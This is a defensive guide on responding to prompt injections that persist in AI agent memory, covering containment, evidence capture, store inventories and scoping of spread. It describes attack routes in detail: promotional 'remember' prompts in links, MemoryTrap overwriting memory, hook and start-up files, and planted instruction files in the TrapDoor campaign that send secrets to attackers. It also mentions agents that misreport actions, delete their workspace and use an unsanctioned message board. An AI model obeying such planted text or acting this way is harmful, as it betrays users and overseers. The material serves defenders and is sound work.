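Making memory read-only is a common recommendation, and Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) lists it among the usual containment steps for a searchable document store, alongside revoking tokens and cutting outbound traffic. This limits the spread of planted text, but new sessions still receive the text already stored. In the earlier invoice example, it would prevent the second note about the attacker's address, but the agent could still read the first note and keep copying invoices to the attacker.

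Some systems can bring back the entry without a search. Microsoft's Foundry service adds user-profile memories at the start of each conversation, and Bedrock loads all the summaries stored under the user's memory ID. NHI Management Group, an industry body concerned with machine accounts, advises teams to isolate retrieval as well as pause writes.

Quarantining one user's memories is less disruptive because it doesn't affect other users, but it depends on how the developer divided the memory. Foundry separates entries by a value called scope, which can identify one user or be the same for everyone. If everyone shares one value, the team can't use scope to isolate one person's memories. Even if each user has a separate scope, the team needs to find out whether other users' agents read the same email or page, because quarantining the first victim's memories doesn't protect those users.

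Containment can also disrupt the business more than expected. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025), which draws on the work of AWS's customer incident response team, reports that improvised containment sometimes did more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent can corrupt the state of systems that depend on it, and isolating a searchable store can take a production service offline. Saul recommends working out in advance how much each option would disrupt the business and who has the authority to accept that disruption.

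It is reasonable to start by disabling both reads and writes for the affected agent's memory, then narrow this to a quarantine once the team knows who was exposed. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises making containment reversible, and the team can switch memory back on if it hasn't deleted anything. If the agent can't work without memory, the team can make the memory read-only and remove the tools that send, pay or delete. This limits the damage, but the agent may still give users false answers, so it is a poor choice when people act on the agent's advice. Turning the whole agent off makes sense when the team has no reliable way to disable its memory, or when the agent keeps causing harm.

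### What to capture before a reset

The team needs enough evidence to reconstruct what the model received and what the software saved. For the compromised session and any later ones that may have read from its stores, it should copy:

- The system prompt, user messages and raw replies. Running the same prompt again is no substitute, because a model can give a different answer.
- The items retrieved in each turn, with their identifiers. These show which later sessions received a planted entry.
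- Tool calls, with their inputs and results. A tool result may be the only place where the attacker's original wording survives.
- Write events, including the time, content, session and job responsible. A background write may not appear in a log of the agent's tool calls. McKerchar recommends logging every memory write as a security event.
- The current stores and any earlier versions. These help the team see what changed and when.
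- The model version and the agent's settings. AI Investigations warns that providers update models without notice, and within weeks it may be impossible to establish which version was running.

Some products keep a useful history by default. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, Memory Bank adds a record to a version history whenever it creates or changes an entry, and nobody can edit that record afterwards. Google Cloud's *Generate memories* explains that each record contains both the information the model extracted and the final text after merging. If merging has changed the attacker's wording, a responder can compare the two.

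AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* warns that Bedrock doesn't log prompts and responses by default. Unless the team turned on this logging before the incident, they can see that an application called a model, but not what the application sent or received.

Microsoft notes that AI systems often keep few logs and delete them quickly to protect users' privacy, which leaves investigators with less evidence. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory when it is no longer needed. That is sensible in normal operation, but an automatic purge during an incident can remove the entry under investigation. The team should pause deletion for the affected records and restrict access to the copies, which may contain users' private conversations. Some providers keep logs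 for 30 days or less, so AI Investigations advises asking them on the first day to retain the relevant records.

### Why an early memory reset causes trouble

If the team resets memory to remove the attacker's text quickly, without copying the memory first, it loses information it needs to work out how far the incident spread. CoSAI lists resetting memory as a containment measure for agents with memory, but it also tells responders to make forensic copies first.

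In the hiring example, the planted note says that applicants from one staffing agency need no further checks. The team can search other stores for the agency's name. The note's creation time shows the earliest that later sessions could have read it, and its identifier may appear in their retrieval logs. Suppose a second recruiter's agent has already read the note and saved its own version. If the team wipes the first recruiter's memory without keeping a copy, it may not know to search for the agency's name, and the second version can stay in use.

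After a reset, investigators can't tell from an empty store whether the injection wrote nothing or the reset removed what it wrote. A reset can also be irreversible, as in Foundry, where deleting a whole memory store permanently removes every user's entries.

### How mistakes show up later

Mistakes in the first few hours often leave evidence that a reviewer can check:

| Mistake | What the team may see later |
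|---|---|
| Ending the session before blocking writes | A new memory entry dated shortly after the session closed, even though the first check found nothing |
| Leaving background jobs running | Summaries or index entries created after the supposed write block |
| Copying the stores before writes have stopped | An index containing a passage that is missing from the copied source document |
| Making memory read-only and leaving reads on | New sessions that retrieve the planted entry or act on it, although no new entries have appeared |
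| Quarantining too few users | The same false fact or unwanted action in another user's session |
| Leaving exposed credentials active | Actions by the agent's account in outside services after containment |
| Resetting memory before copying it | Harmful actions that the team can't trace to an entry, or planted text that returns from another store |
| Failing to record the model version | Different behaviour in a later test, with no way to tell whether the repair or a model update caused it |

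Timestamps are the easiest of these to check. If any entry is newer than the write block, the block didn't cover everything, most likely because nobody had listed a particular store or job.

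## Listing every store the turn could write to

Once the first containment steps are in place, the team should list every store that the compromised turn could have changed, whether or not a log shows a write. Any store missing from the list will also be missing from the copies made for evidence. The team should build the list from the system's permissions, tools and background jobs rather than from the agent's own account, which may leave out what the agent saved.

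### Working from accounts, tools and background jobs

The turn could write only to stores that the agent's account could change. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually runs under the developer's own login, so it can change nearly any file that the developer can, including notes for unrelated projects. A hosted assistant may have access only to one user's mailbox, calendar and memory. The team should look up the permissions actually in force, because they may be wider than those in the design document.

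Next, the team lists every tool that can leave text somewhere, such as a memory tool, a file editor, a ticketing system, a calendar or a program that runs shell commands. If the log of tool calls is complete, the team can later cross out most stores whose tools the turn never used. This doesn't work for files that a shell command could reach, because one command can start a program that writes to dozens of files without another tool call.

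Background jobs extend the list further, because they copy text from place to place without involving the agent. Let $W_0$ contain the session's transcript and every place that the turn's account and tools could change. Each job $j$ reads from some places, $\text{in}(j)$, and writes to others, $\text{out}(j)$. The list then grows in rounds:

$$W_{k+1} = W_k \;\cup \bigcup_{j:\ \text{in}(j)\,\cap\, W_k \neq \varnothing} \text{out}(j).$$

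Whenever a job reads from a store on the list, the team adds every store that job writes to. They repeat this until a round adds no new stores, then keep every store that a later session could read.

In the hiring example, suppose the recruiter's agent can edit applicants' records and save files in a folder of interview notes. $W_0$ contains those two places and the transcript. The first round adds the recruiter's saved memories, because a memory extractor reads transcripts, and the company's shared document index, because an indexer reads the folder. The second round adds the hiring team's wiki, because a weekly job searches the index and posts a digest there. The indexer also reads the wiki, but the index is already on the list, so the third round adds nothing. The turn could therefore have changed the memories, the index and the wiki, even though the agent has no tool that writes to any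 of them.

The team should also check the list against what a new session loads. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, traced what 12 agent products load, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Their software analysed each product's source code for places it loads text from, then ran the product to confirm them. It found 282 places, an average of more than 20 per product, that an attacker could use to make planted text last longer or carry more authority. Vendors leave many such places undocumented, so a list made from the manual will probably be too short.

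A team without such software can start a new session on a test copy of the agent, capture everything the model receives, and trace each passage back to a file, database or service. This won't reveal text that the agent loads only when it opens a particular folder or runs a search, so the team should repeat the capture during a few typical tasks.

Noting how each store's text gets into a session also helps. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 486 test cases with text planted in an agent's memory, its files or connected applications' data. They detected writes by comparing the stores' contents and reading the tool log. When the software loaded a store by default, the planted text always reached the next session. When the agent had to look it up, the text arrived about half the time. In 79% of the cases where stored text failed to arrive, the agent had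 never run a search. Stores that load by default should therefore be searched first.

### Deliberate and automatic writes

A write is deliberate if the agent's model calls a tool to make it, and automatic if other software makes it. Responders can find deliberate writes among the session's tool calls. Automatic writes, such as those made by fact extraction, summarising and indexing, happen separately, so any record of them is in another component's log.

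Pulipaka and colleagues note that ChatGPT's model saves memories by calling a tool, whereas Mem0 uses a separate memory manager that monitors the conversation. If a company switches from the first design to the second, a search for memory tool calls may return nothing even though the software is still saving memories.

Dash and colleagues tested their four triggers for memory writes on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. They used 3,240 test cases, and counted a write as successful if the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it turned up in memory:

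| Trigger for the write | Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Explicit instruction | A command that waits for the user to agree | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Standing policy in the system prompt | A false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
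| Standing policy in the system prompt | A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Compaction | A claim repeated across several inputs | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| End of a task | An extra step in a saved procedure | Not supported | Not supported | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The "later effect" columns give the share of stored cases in which the content influenced a later session.

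On OpenClaw, compaction stored planted content more than twice as often as a plain command to remember it. A team that lists only the stores with a "save" tool would miss this route. Commands that wait for the user's agreement were the most successful on OpenClaw. With these commands, the agent reads the text in one turn and writes to memory in a later one, after the user types an ordinary "yes". The later turn is also compromised because the injected text is still in its context, so the team should check the tools and permissions of every turn from the injection to the end of the session.

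The two agents also load memory differently. Hermes puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. This difference probably explains much of the gap in later effects, and is consistent with what Xie and colleagues found.

All these tests used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the researchers supplied the emails, Slack messages and web pages as labelled text instead of having the agent fetch them, so the rates may be quite different in other setups. What matters for the inventory is that every trigger produced some writes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes from other attacks that anything in the context that can influence what the agent decides to store is part of the route into memory.

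### Personal memory

Personal memory holds facts and preferences about one user, and that user's later sessions read them. Most teams would check this store first, but they can be wrong about how an entry got there, as Microsoft's finding on what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning shows.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported at least 50 promotional prompts from 31 companies, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, such as health and finance. The companies' "Summarize with AI" buttons linked to a real assistant's website and carried the prompt in the web address, so clicking a button put the prompt into the user's input box. Free software for making these buttons was already available, marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

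Because the prompt arrives in the user's input box, the user appears in the conversation to be asking the assistant to remember the company. A responder who looks for hidden text in an email or web page may not find any, and could easily conclude that the user meant to save the entry. The link is better evidence. Microsoft advises security teams to search email, Teams messages and click records for links that open AI assistants with prompts containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

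Microsoft says it filters known injection patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content and monitors for new attacks. Separating outside content probably helps less when the prompt arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft doesn't report removing entries that assistants had already saved, but it tells users to review their saved memories and delete suspicious ones. Microsoft 365 Copilot users can do this in the personalisation settings.

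Copilot also records memory changes in the organisation's audit log, in a field called `MemoryUpdated`. Microsoft describes a hypothetical attack in which an assistant reads a shared document and changes its memory days later, in an unrelated conversation. An analyst who searched the log only around the time the user opened the document would miss the change.

Some assistants write to memory without the user asking. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes an office assistant that starts work whenever an email or calendar invitation arrives. Depending on its design, the assistant saves the message as a summary, a set of facts, a procedure or the original text. In tests of five agents, about 98% of planted content got into memory and about 60% later influenced the agent. The user may never have opened the email, so a team that reviews only the conversations users started would miss these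 writes.

### Running summaries

After compaction, the model reads the running summary in place of the original messages for the rest of the session. It may also read the summary in later sessions if the software saves it, as in Unit 42's demonstration. The summary is usually recorded in the transcript or in the log of the model call that produced it.

Teams tend to miss summaries because summaries look like part of the conversation. An analyst may find the attacker's web page in the transcript and mark the exposure as over once the page leaves the context window, even though the summary still carries the page's contents into later turns.

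Compaction varies by product. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found seven compaction strategies. Some software has a model summarise old text, and some cuts it. Cutting doesn't create a new store, but a summary needs its own row in the inventory, with a note of where the software keeps it and for how long.

### Notes and task files

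Agents on long jobs leave files for later sessions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that some coding agents keep drafts, the state of the command line and other work files outside the context window so they can resume after an interruption. The agent usually writes these files deliberately, and its tool log records the edits.

One such file is the progress record in *LH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents on long business tasks. The file lists the steps the agent has completed, and each task's instructions require a new session to read it first. If a compromised turn added "security review" to the completed steps, the next session would skip the review. A responder could read the whole file and find nothing that resembles an instruction, because the planted content is only a false statement about which steps are done.

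Task files are also easy to miss because a long session may edit hundreds of them. If the project uses version control, the team can compare the files with the last version before the injection. Temporary folders and personal workspaces often have no version history, so the copies made during containment may be the only record.

### Shared document indexes and caches

An indexer may read a folder every few minutes and copy new passages into a searchable index. The compromised agent only has to save a file in that folder for the file's contents to reach everyone whose agent searches the index. The indexer's job log records the write to the index, probably under the indexer's account, so a search for the compromised agent's account name wouldn't find it.

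The index may also have no clear owner. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler argues that companies should treat memory files and document indexes as important operational data. In practice, each index should have an owner who knows which folders feed it. Otherwise the team may have to work this out during the incident.

Caches keep fetched pages, tool results or finished answers for reuse. If a compromised turn fetched the attacker's web page, another session may receive the cached copy even after the original has been cleaned. Software writes to caches automatically and may log only whether it found a saved copy. Many sessions can read an entry that lasts a week, but teams often leave caches off the list because their contents expire.

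The prompt caches that AI companies offer don't need a row, because they save computation when an application sends the same text again and don't supply text of their own. A list of approved stores can also be incomplete. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR, roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board, though the incident did not involve a prompt injection.

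### Instruction, skill and settings files

Instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code and `AGENTS.md` for Codex, set out how an agent should work on a project or for a particular person. Planted text is especially dangerous in these files because the software presents them to the model as instructions. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code introduces them with a statement that they override its default behaviour and that the model must follow them exactly.

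A compromised turn can change a project's instruction files with an ordinary file edit. Teams share these files along with their code, so everyone who works on the project may then load the change. The change may also go unnoticed, because people think of the files as documentation written by a colleague.

*Bad Memory* (2026) distinguishes between the visible files that users and agents maintain in a workspace and the memory that a product keeps in hidden folders. Version control usually provides a history of the visible files. A team that checks only the project's code repository will miss the hidden files, which may have no history.

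Li and colleagues found many of these less obvious locations. Codex loads a memory summary from the user's home folder. OpenClaw gives the highest level of authority to the files it loads about its identity and tools, and it also keeps daily memory files. Claude Code looks for another `CLAUDE.md` when it works on a file in a new folder. Some products load the names of files and folders, so a file can affect a session before the agent opens it.

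#### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

A demonstration by Cisco, which its researchers named MemoryTrap, reached several such files after one routine approval. The user asked Claude Code to set up a project. Claude Code offered to install the software packages that the project needed, and the user agreed. An installation script then ran with the user's permissions and made three changes:

1. It overwrote the `MEMORY.md` file for every project on the machine. In the version that Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt.
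2. It changed the global settings for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. The new hook ran before every prompt and added text to the model's context.
3. It changed the start-up file of the command line, so that each launch of Claude Code turned automatic memory back on even if the user had disabled it.

Cisco then asked the poisoned agent where to store a secret key. It recommended putting the key directly in the project's source code and gave no warning.

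The attack began with malicious code in a package rather than a prompt injection, but it is still a good test of an inventory. The installation script made the writes, so the agent's tool log might show only a single command to install packages. A list based on the user's account permissions would include the other projects, the hook and the start-up file, which a team would miss if it listed only the current project's memory.

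After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that user memories no longer go into the system prompt. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the software security organisation OWASP, one of the researchers calls this the right fix for the path they found. The change gives planted memories less authority, but Anthropic told Cisco that it considers the user of the machine fully trusted, and that scripts running as the user may change settings and memories. The settings and memory files therefore remain writable after the update, and a team should check all three locations on any machine that ran such a script.

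#### Planted instruction files in real attacks

Criminals have used similar locations in the TrapDoor campaign. The Hacker News (2026), quoting the security company Socket, reports that the first activity appeared on May 22, 2026, and that the campaign included more than 384 malicious package versions. The attackers planted `CLAUDE.md` files and `.cursorrules`, the equivalent for the Cursor code editor. Hidden instructions told AI assistants to run a supposed security scan that found secrets and sent them to the attackers. The packages also used hooks, scheduled jobs and remote login settings to stay on the machine, so a team that deleted only the instruction files would leave other ways back in.

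The attackers also proposed adding such files to popular open-source AI projects, including LangChain and Langflow. Socket thinks they were testing whether the files could get in through the normal process for outside contributions. Maintainers may be exposed even if they reject the proposal. In the version of Gemini CLI that Li and colleagues studied, the agent searched all subfolders for instruction files when it started, so a maintainer who used it to review a proposed change could have loaded a planted file before deciding whether to accept it. Google has since released a version with mitigations.

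Skills are short instruction files for particular tasks, and a malicious one can write to other stores. *Bad Memory* cites a report by the security company Snyk on skills from the ClawHub marketplace that altered OpenClaw's `SOUL.md` and `MEMORY.md` files. Deleting the skill doesn't undo those changes, which is why *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that removing a malicious skill isn't enough. Some agents, including Hermes according to Dash and colleagues, also revise their own skills after using them. A poisoned skill can therefore change without further input from the attacker, so an edit date later than the compromised turn doesn't rule out that turn as the source.

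Settings files belong on the list even when they contain no prose, because they can run commands or approve actions in advance. Check Point Research points out that Claude Code stores its project settings in the code repository. Anyone who can commit to the project can alter them, and everyone who later copies the project gets the altered settings. The repository's history records the change, but reviewers may pay less attention to it than to a code change.

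### Other agents' memory

One agent can write to another's memory without a tool for doing so. Nine of the 12 products that Li and colleagues studied load skills from the same folder in the user's home directory. If a compromised turn in one product saves a skill there, up to eight others may load it. Turning off the first product doesn't remove the skill, and its logs won't record which of the others have read it.

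A compromised turn can also spread the attacker's text through sub-agents. In many coding products, a small definition file contains a sub-agent's system prompt, so a turn that can edit the file can change how the sub-agent behaves whenever the main agent calls it. The turn may also give a sub-agent a task that includes the attacker's text, and the sub-agent may save its own notes. The team should use the log of delegated tasks to find the sub-agents' stores and list them along with the main agent's.

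Teams miss these stores because they usually investigate a single product or account. An employee may use three coding agents on the same laptop, each listed under a different owner in the company's records, so the inventory should cover the machine and the employee's accounts as well as the agent that raised the alert.

### Tickets, wikis, calendars and other business systems

A business system counts as a store if agents read from it. A compromised turn might add a comment to a support ticket, change a wiki page or put instructions in a meeting description. The next agent to summarise the ticket, search the wiki or prepare the user for the meeting would read that text. Colleagues would read it too, and might copy it into other documents.

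These are usually deliberate writes, and the application keeps its own record of them. If the agent uses the employee's login, the change may appear under the employee's name, but the team can match its time and content against the agent's tool calls. The team shouldn't assume that a human made every change missing from the agent's visible reply.

Sent email and code history are also records that a later session may read, though they don't look like places for notes. In the earlier invoice example, a later session that checks how the agent sent the last invoice would find the attacker's address among the recipients. Li and colleagues found that when Claude Code starts, it loads the messages attached to the five most recent code changes. An agent that writes such messages can therefore leave text for the next session even if someone reverses its changes to the code.

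Security teams may overlook business systems because other departments run them and their contents look like ordinary work. The team should ask each system's owner for a list of changes made by the affected accounts. The owner can also say which automated jobs copy data out of the system, and those destinations may need to be added to the list of stores.

### An inventory for the team to fill in

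The table below has one row for each kind of store, but a team should add a row for every separate location. Two memory folders on the same laptop need two rows if different agents read them. The team can fill in most of the table before an incident and complete the last column once it knows which turn was compromised. An "unknown" in that column should count as "yes" until someone checks the permissions and jobs. The first row uses the hiring agent as an example.

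| Store | Record of writes | Location and owner | Writing tool or job | Later readers | Loads by default or on search? | Could this turn write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: recruiter's saved memories | Memory service's change log | Hiring assistant; HR systems team | Extraction job after each session | The same recruiter's sessions | By default | Yes |
| Personal memory | Tool log, memory change log or audit log | | | | | |
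| Running summaries | Transcript or log of summarising calls | | | | | |
| Notes and task files | Tool log, version history or evidence copy | | | | | |
| Shared document indexes | Indexer's job log | | | | | |
| Caches | Cache entries and their creation times | | | | | |
| Instruction and skill files | Version history or file comparison | | | | | |
| Settings, hooks and start-up files | Version history or comparison with a clean machine | | | | | |
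| Other agents' memory and shared folders | Delegated-task log and each agent's own logs | | | | | |
| Tickets, wikis, calendars, sent email and code history | Each application's change history | | | | | |
| Anything else found in a new session's input | Captured input from a test session | | | | | |

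## Working out how far the effects have spread

The inventory covers a single turn. By the time a team finishes it, other sessions may have read from the stores on the list and copied the planted text elsewhere, as happened in all five memory systems that Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. One such path is enough to prove an attack. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that recovery is harder, because it has to deal with every place where the planted content could take effect later. The team therefore needs a way to follow all the paths at once and to know when it has reached the end of them.

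### The scoping procedure

The procedure alternates between sessions and stores:

1. Start with the session that contained the compromised turn, plus any other session that read the same malicious source.
2. List every store that those sessions could write to, including stores that background jobs fill from them.
3. Add every session that read a listed store after planted text could have reached it.
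4. Add every store that the new sessions could write to, again including background jobs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a round adds nothing new.

In symbols, let $S_0$ be the starting sessions and $W_0$ the stores they could write to. Let $T(x)$ be the earliest time at which planted text could have reached store $x$. Then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \{s : s \text{ read some } x \in W_k \text{ after } T(x)\}, \qquad W_{k+1} = W_k \cup \bigcup_{s \in S_{k+1}} \text{writable}(s).$$

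The simplest choice for $T(x)$ is the time of first exposure, used for every store. This includes some sessions that couldn't have received the text, but it is hard to get wrong. A team can instead work out a separate time for each store. This gives a smaller set but needs more care, because a later round may find a session that could have written to a store earlier than assumed. The team then has to add that store's earlier readers.

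The team can stop after a round that adds no stores, because a session enters the set only by reading a listed store. The result is correct only for the moment the team runs the procedure. If people can still open sessions that read the listed stores, the set keeps growing, so the team should run the procedure again once containment is complete.

### Starting the clock at first exposure

Suppose the recruiter's agent read the CV on 3 March and somebody noticed the odd approval on 24 March. A team that counts sessions from 24 March would miss the ones that loaded the planted note in the previous three weeks. The team should count from 3 March, when the CV entered the agent's context. The date on the note is a less reliable starting point because the agent may have saved something else first.

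Another person's agent may have opened the CV before the recruiter's did. Microsoft's audit records for Copilot list the files, emails and other resources that the assistant used in each interaction. For each resource, they give an identifier and show whether Copilot read, created or changed it, and whether a detector found a prompt injection in it. The team can search these records for the CV's identifier across all users. The search should include interactions that the detector didn't flag, since it may have missed the same text on another day. The attacker may also have sent the text in a second file, so the team should also search for the sender, any links and distinctive phrases.

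Old records may no longer exist. Microsoft keeps audit records of interactions with other companies' AI applications for 180 days, and only for customers who have turned on paid logging.

Sometimes the first sign of an incident is a harmful action with no known cause. The team then has to work backwards to the cause before it can run the procedure. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its own workspace. The audit traces the deletion command back to a memory the agent had retrieved, then to the write that saved it, and finally to outside text that the agent had mistaken for a user's preference.

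That audit had a record of each step. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a research agent had produced a false report. The agent's log was good enough to rule out the web pages it had read, which left its knowledge base as the suspected source. But the log did not record individual function calls, so it still left 1,518 of the 1,895 places in the code where the false content could have entered. Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin that links sections of code to what the agent was doing, such as searching a knowledge base. An analyst using Origin found the correct entry point in all eight incidents they studied. The tool is for applications whose code fixes the order of steps, so it doesn't cover agents like OpenClaw, where the model decides what to do next.

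Some teams will never find the source. *Memory poisoning in AI agents* (Schneider, 2026) describes an agent that summarises email for weeks without recording which message each summary came from. If the agent later misbehaves, nobody may be able to tell which email was responsible or when the incident began. The safest start date for the incident is then the last date on which somebody can show the store was clean, such as the date of a backup that responders have searched. That date could be months back, but guessing a more recent one would hide the fact that nobody knows when the incident began.

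### Counting by permissions and by logs

A team can run the procedure using permissions or logs. The permission-based scope includes every store that a session could have changed, even without a recorded write. If the records of reads are incomplete, it also includes every session that could have read a listed store. The log-based scope includes only recorded writes and recorded retrievals of the affected entries.

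In the hiring example, the recruiter's agent could have changed five stores: the applicants' records, the folder of interview notes, the recruiter's saved memories, the document index and the hiring team's wiki. Suppose no other agent opened the CV. Since 3 March, 46 other sessions have read at least one of these stores. Those sessions could write to 25 more stores, including colleagues' saved memories and the tickets that the onboarding team uses. Another 60 sessions read from those 25 stores, but they could write only to stores already on the list, so the procedure stops at 30 stores.

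The logs show a much smaller spread. They record two writes from the compromised turn: a comment on the applicant's record and the note in the recruiter's memory. Eighteen sessions retrieved one or the other. Four of these sessions then wrote to four more stores, but no other session retrieved those new entries before the team cut off access.

| Step | Sessions by permissions | Stores by permissions | Sessions by logs | Stores by logs |
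|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised turn | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| After one round | 47 | 30 | 19 | 6 |
| After two rounds | 107 | 30 | 19 | 6 |

The log-based count includes everything the four sessions wrote after retrieving an affected entry, even text that looks unrelated. If the team counted only writes that resembled the planted note, it would be judging the content before searching it.

### When the smaller scope is safe

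The log-based scope is safe if the logs record every write to a store, every read that brought stored text into a session, and the provenance of every entry, including everything in the model's context when it wrote that entry.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) proves a version of this condition. The paper is about deleting a user's private data, but removing an attacker's text also requires finding everything that one input may have influenced. It treats the model that writes memories as a function $W(\text{ctx}, \theta, \omega)$ of its context, weights and randomness. Suppose the record lists everything in the context as a parent of the new entry. If the bad input is not among that entry's ancestors, the context held nothing derived from it, so the input can't have affected what the model wrote. Applying this argument to each entry in order of creation covers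 the whole store.

The proof assumes that inputs are independent, but an attacker can easily violate this assumption by sending the same text twice. The agent can also violate it. If it emails the planted text to a colleague and the reply quotes it, the text comes back as what looks like a new input. The team should treat each repeated copy as another starting point.

Recording everything in the context as a parent of each new entry produces long lists, but recording only the inputs that the entry most resembles can leave traces behind after erasure. Ameur and colleagues compared the two methods by having a small model write memories from 128 sessions of long conversations, in which they had planted 35 secrets such as door codes. With the full record, one turn had 58.2 descendants on average, and erasing them along with the original messages left no trace of the secrets that the tests could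 find. With a record of only the three most similar items, one turn had 2.5 descendants on average, but 3 of the 35 secrets still left a readable trace. When a larger model wrote the memories, erasure based on the shorter record missed 13 of 71.

With the larger model, the shorter record failed for 18% of the secrets, although it looks much more manageable. An attacker's text might behave differently from a door code, but nothing in the experiment suggests that resemblance reliably indicates influence.

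#### How one missing link breaks it

Reads are the easiest step to miss when tracing how far the effects have spread. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) compared two ways of giving stored text to GPT-4.1. The tool log recorded the retrieval in all 39 attacks where the agent searched memory with a tool, but in none of the 57 where other software inserted the memory into the context. Common logging standards support recording such insertions, but the operator has to turn this on. Dash and colleagues found that the agent Hermes loads its memory at the start of every session. For agents like this, the team can assume that every later session read the memory, without needing a retrieval log.

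Provenance records can also leave out part of the context. When Ameur and colleagues connected their system to Mem0, they found that it gives its model the last ten messages along with the retrieved memories. A record based only on retrieved memories would have missed those messages. The complete version took about 140 lines of code, so the effort involved is a weak reason for going without one.

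A vendor's fault can leave a gap in the audit log that customers cannot see. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without logging the access. Heise online's *AI assistant* reports that asking for a summary without a link to the document was enough to cause this. Microsoft fixed the fault in the summer of 2025 without telling customers. Anyone who relies on audit records from before the fix could miss a session that read the malicious file.

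In the hiring example, suppose one of the 18 sessions also ran a shell command that saved its own version of the note in the interview folder, and no log recorded it. The indexer copies the file into the document index, and 20 sessions outside the log-based scope retrieve the passage. The log-based count stays at 19 sessions, but the correct number is at least 39 and could be higher, because those 20 sessions may have written to other stores. The team gets no warning, because the logs look the same as they would if the write had never happened. The permission-based scope already includes the folder, the index and all 20 sessions.

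### Using the smaller set first and the larger set as the limit

The team should start with the 6 stores and 19 sessions in the log-based scope, because they are the most likely to contain planted text or to have acted on it. It should then check the other 24 stores in the permission-based scope, starting with those that load by default, followed by those with many readers.

The team needs to search each of the 24 stores or write down why it left one out. "No recorded write" is an acceptable reason only for a store whose log the team has shown to be complete. The 88 sessions outside the log-based scope can wait until the team has examined the stores they read. If a store never held planted text, the team can drop the sessions that are in scope only because they read that store.

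Disagreements between the two sets reveal errors in the logs or the inventory. If planted text turns up in one of the 24 stores with no logged write, some log has missed a write, and the team has to reconsider every exclusion that relied on the same log. If the logs contain a write to a store outside the 30 in the inventory, the inventory is incomplete. The team should add the store, find out which permission or background job it overlooked, and run the procedure again.

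### Memory that several users or agents share

An entry can affect another user even if no attacker designed it to. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that keep one memory or conversation history for several people. In one example, a user asks how many patients a hospital had last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition, and a later user who means the calendar year gets the wrong number with no sign of the error.

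In tests on two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace, one user's harmless entries changed later users' results in 57% to 71% of runs. The researchers chose later tasks that were related to the saved entry, so the rate across all requests would be lower. The agents also used GPT-4o, an older model. For scoping, the exact rate matters less than the fact that these failures are silent, because a team that waits for other users to complain will underestimate the spread.

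Planted text can also pass between agents that never exchange a message. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which each agent has a private memory and the software promotes useful items to a shared one. One agent might save a planted item privately, the software might promote it several rounds later, and another agent might then retrieve it. A log of messages between the agents would contain none of this. In the scoping procedure, promotion counts as a background job that reads private memory and writes to shared memory.

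An agent with its memory turned off is still in scope. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites tests in which some agents, with their memory interface disabled, passed goals to later agents through shared files. The team should check every shared location the agent can reach, whatever its memory setting.

Good records distinguish the run that wrote a bad memory from the runs that read it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, includes separate links for the two. The responder needs to find out what malicious content the writing run had read, and what each reading run did afterwards, including what else it saved.

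### Harm already done outside the stores

The sessions in scope may have sent messages, paid invoices or disclosed data, and cleaning the agent's memory won't reverse any of this. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to assess such damage after an agent has gone off task. A model works backwards through the agent's steps from a suspected point and lists the changes that succeeded. It then separates the reversible changes from the irreversible ones, and refers the case to a person if the agent changed anything.

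They count a change as irreversible if no available operation can restore the earlier state from information that still exists. Overwriting a file is therefore irreversible if nobody kept a copy, even though the agent still has permission to edit the file. They also search backward for the start of the trouble, and stop only after several normal steps in a row because an agent may return to its task between harmful actions.

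A response team can use the same method by hand for each session in scope, starting with the log-based set. It should confirm each action with the outside service, because the agent may have reported an action that failed or left out one that succeeded.

| Effect | Where to confirm it | How it can widen the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Message sent | Records of the mail or chat service | The recipient's agent may have saved the message |
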